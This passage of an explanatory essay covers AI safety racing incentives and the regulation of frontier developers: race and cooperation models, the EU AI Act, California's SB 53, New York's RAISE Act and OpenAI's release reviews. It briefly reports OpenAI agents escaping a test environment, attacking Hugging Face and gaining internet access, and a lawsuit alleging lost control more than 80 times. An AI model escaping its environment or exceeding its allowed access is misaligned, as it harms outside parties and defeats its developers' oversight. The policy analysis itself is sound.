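If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

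*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win while taking precautions, so it has less to lose by skipping them.

The table uses the model's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
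| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. Teams that know they are weak take risks to catch up, and when everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by *e*, so if its lead is 0.1 and *e* is 1, it accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

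However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Halving it in the first row of the table would cut the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

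Today's developers are probably closest to the table's last row, since public tests and leaderboards show roughly where each one stands. But the percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes one race with one winner. The model also assumes that a disaster would hurt all the companies equally, as the 2021 analysis *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out. That might be true of an engineered pandemic, but Grok's sexualised images harmed the people in the photographs and not xAI's competitors.

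*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents another mathematical model, in which companies keep racing no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A company facing a risky investment normally gains by waiting, but the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. Holding back alone also offers little protection, because a company would suffer from a shared catastrophe even if its rival caused it.

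### Customers, courts and cooperation

Askell and colleagues agree that competition can reduce safety, but they don't think it has to. Being first may matter less than developers assume, because a later company can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responds. The competition may also have no fixed end, and if it goes on for years, companies can build trust and retaliate against rivals that cheat.

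Drug companies also want to sell their products quickly, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. These forces raise *f* in the inequality.

Cooperation between two companies can be modelled as a game in which cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work. The companies can still compete in everything else. Suppose each earns 10 if both do the work and 4 if neither does. If only one does it, that company earns 2 and the other earns 12. A company that thinks its rival will do the work with probability *p* expects to earn 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by doing it and 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) by skipping it. Its expected earnings are therefore 2 higher if it skips the work, whatever the value of *p*.

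Suppose customers and courts reduce the reward for skipping alone from 12 to 8. Doing the work is then the better choice if *p* is above one half. If they also reduce the payoff when both companies skip from 4 to 3, *p* only has to be above one third. Penalties can therefore be enough even if they don't make safety work the better choice against every rival, as long as each company has some confidence that the other will do the work.

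Companies can increase that confidence by showing one another how careful they are, as Askell and colleagues want them to. In the race model, the dangerous knowledge is about how capable rivals are, because it leads teams to take more risks. In practice, it is hard to share one kind of information without the other, because a detailed safety report usually reveals something about what the model can do.

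Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and even experts can't tell whether a neural network is safe by inspecting it. Published ratings help a little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. But ratings don't help people harmed by a product they never bought, so the law matters more for them.

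In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other escapes by its agents, in a case that tests how far existing law can reach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

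The state relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which existed long before AI agents. If it wins, developers will have a stronger reason to keep their safety promises, though some may respond by promising less. Because the harm occurred during testing, liability could make both red-teaming and skipping it more expensive.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU requires adversarial testing of the largest models, while the American state laws mainly require disclosure.

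| Rule | Whom it covers | Tests or disclosure | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Requires evaluation and adversarial testing | Doesn't specify who or what does the testing |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Adds outside evaluation, with exceptions | Calls for qualified evaluators, but not human preference labels |
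| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Requires disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own published framework | No requirement for labellers or human red-teamers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly the same developers, from 1 January 2027 | Closely follows California | No separate requirement for either |

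Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to use methods that reflect the state of the art, document their adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The threshold depends on training compute, so a company with little revenue must comply if its model is big enough. That company could presumably do much of the testing with an automated attacker such as GPT-Red.

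The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. It calls for independent outside evaluators unless, for example, the developer has searched and can't find qualified ones. Its list of possible methods includes red-teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million. In the example above, an 8% chance of that fine would outweigh the $22 million the developer gained by skipping the work.

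There is disagreement over how far the Act applies inside a developer's laboratory. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. On one reading, the July attack on Hugging Face falls outside the Act because OpenAI was testing unreleased models; on another, the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life. Agents that escape from a simulation onto the real internet don't fit neatly into either pre-market testing or real-world testing.

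California's law has been in force since January 2026. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ threshold. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.

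The law requires large developers to explain how they test and to follow what they have written, but doesn't prescribe any particular test. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Flattery, bad medical advice and fake nude images fall outside that definition. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require them.

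Penalties are at most $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would hardly deter a developer that would lose $35 million through delay. The law's bigger effect may come from publicity, since journalists, investors and rival companies can compare what a developer promised with what it did.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the first version of New York's law counted a model only if its training had also cost over $100 million in computing, while the final version uses California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's financial regulator will have broad power to make and enforce rules. New York's requirements could therefore become more detailed than California's.

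In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September 2026, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress to create a general federal requirement to test models. None existed then, and none appears to have followed by early December. Lehane (2026) wrote that leading developers "largely set their own rules". A December 2025 executive order had instead told agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

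### Outside testing by agreement

Outside the EU, independent testing still depends largely on the developer's consent. OpenAI invites other organisations to assess its models, summarises their findings in its system cards, and supports them in publishing more after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. This gives customers and regulators information they wouldn't otherwise have, but it also lets OpenAI influence what they learn.

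In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that results from pre-release red-teaming were confidential or needed its approval to publish. It agreed on excerpts with the testers or wrote them jointly, but had the final say over what went into a system card. It also said that it showed testers any summary of their work before release.

Some of this control keeps dangerous details from attackers, but a company could use the same rules to hide an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell which has happened. Testers who rely on a company's goodwill for access also have a reason not to argue over wording.

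California lawmakers have tried to make testers more independent. By September 2026 they had passed one bill to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks and another to set independence standards for AI auditors. Both were then awaiting the governor's decision, and OpenAI supported them.

An industry can also police itself, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the nuclear industry. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. This suggests that voluntary testing works best when it is backed by compulsory rules.

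### OpenAI's release reviews

OpenAI described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, looks at alerts from internal use and has outsiders test its most capable models.

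The company said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its standards, and that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. So a leading developer sometimes accepts delay, which a simple reading of the race model wouldn't predict.

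Some evidence suggests that people inside OpenAI can insist on delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

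These reviews came after a serious failure and under legal pressure. News of California's lawsuit broke on the day OpenAI published its post, although the pause and several of the changes came earlier. OpenAI also sets the standard, gathers the evidence and decides whether a model has passed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI called full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

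In a later post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It proposed that all developers prove their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, but left open what the first limit would be and how a developer would pass the check.

### The case for compulsory testing

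A rule that applies to every competitor reduces the cost of delay. In the example, suppose $25 million of the $35 million comes from customers who switch to a rival that releases first. If the rival has to run the same tests, most of that loss disappears. The total cost of the work falls to about $15 million, less than the $18 million the developer would save by preventing failures. The developer would then do the work even without a fine, as long as it trusted the regulator to enforce the rule on its rival.

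Compulsory testing would also help people who can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product, and it could give testers a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The argument for it is weaker if the regulator has no power over important rivals. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can move fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer looser rules. The EU partly avoids this by regulating whoever sells a model there, wherever the company is based.

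The usual objection is that testing costs small firms too much. A $5 million programme would take at most 1% of revenue from a developer large enough to face California's main duties, but it could ruin a start-up. Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, including his own company. That is a reasonable way to limit the burden, but it leaves out smaller developers whose models may still be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

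Another objection is that developers will do the minimum needed to pass. A developer could meet a rule requiring "adversarial testing" with a week of attacks by experts or an afternoon with an old list of English prompts, and could document either. In the inequality, such a rule adds a penalty for skipping the work but not for doing it badly. Mistral's failing grade shows that being based in the EU doesn't guarantee good safety work, although the grade came out in July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. A regulator could make minimal compliance harder by running its own unannounced tests, or by letting independent testers choose what to look for.

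Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. A law written in 2022 might have required a certain number of human harmlessness labels, and would now force developers to pay for work that models can partly do. Requiring a fixed set of attacks would be worse, because developers could train their models to resist those particular attacks. California avoids the problem by letting each developer write its own framework, but this also lets the developer choose how demanding to be. The EU's "state of the art" standard can change as methods improve, but somebody has to decide what it means each year. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology to do this well, and developers are trying to hire the same experts who have it.
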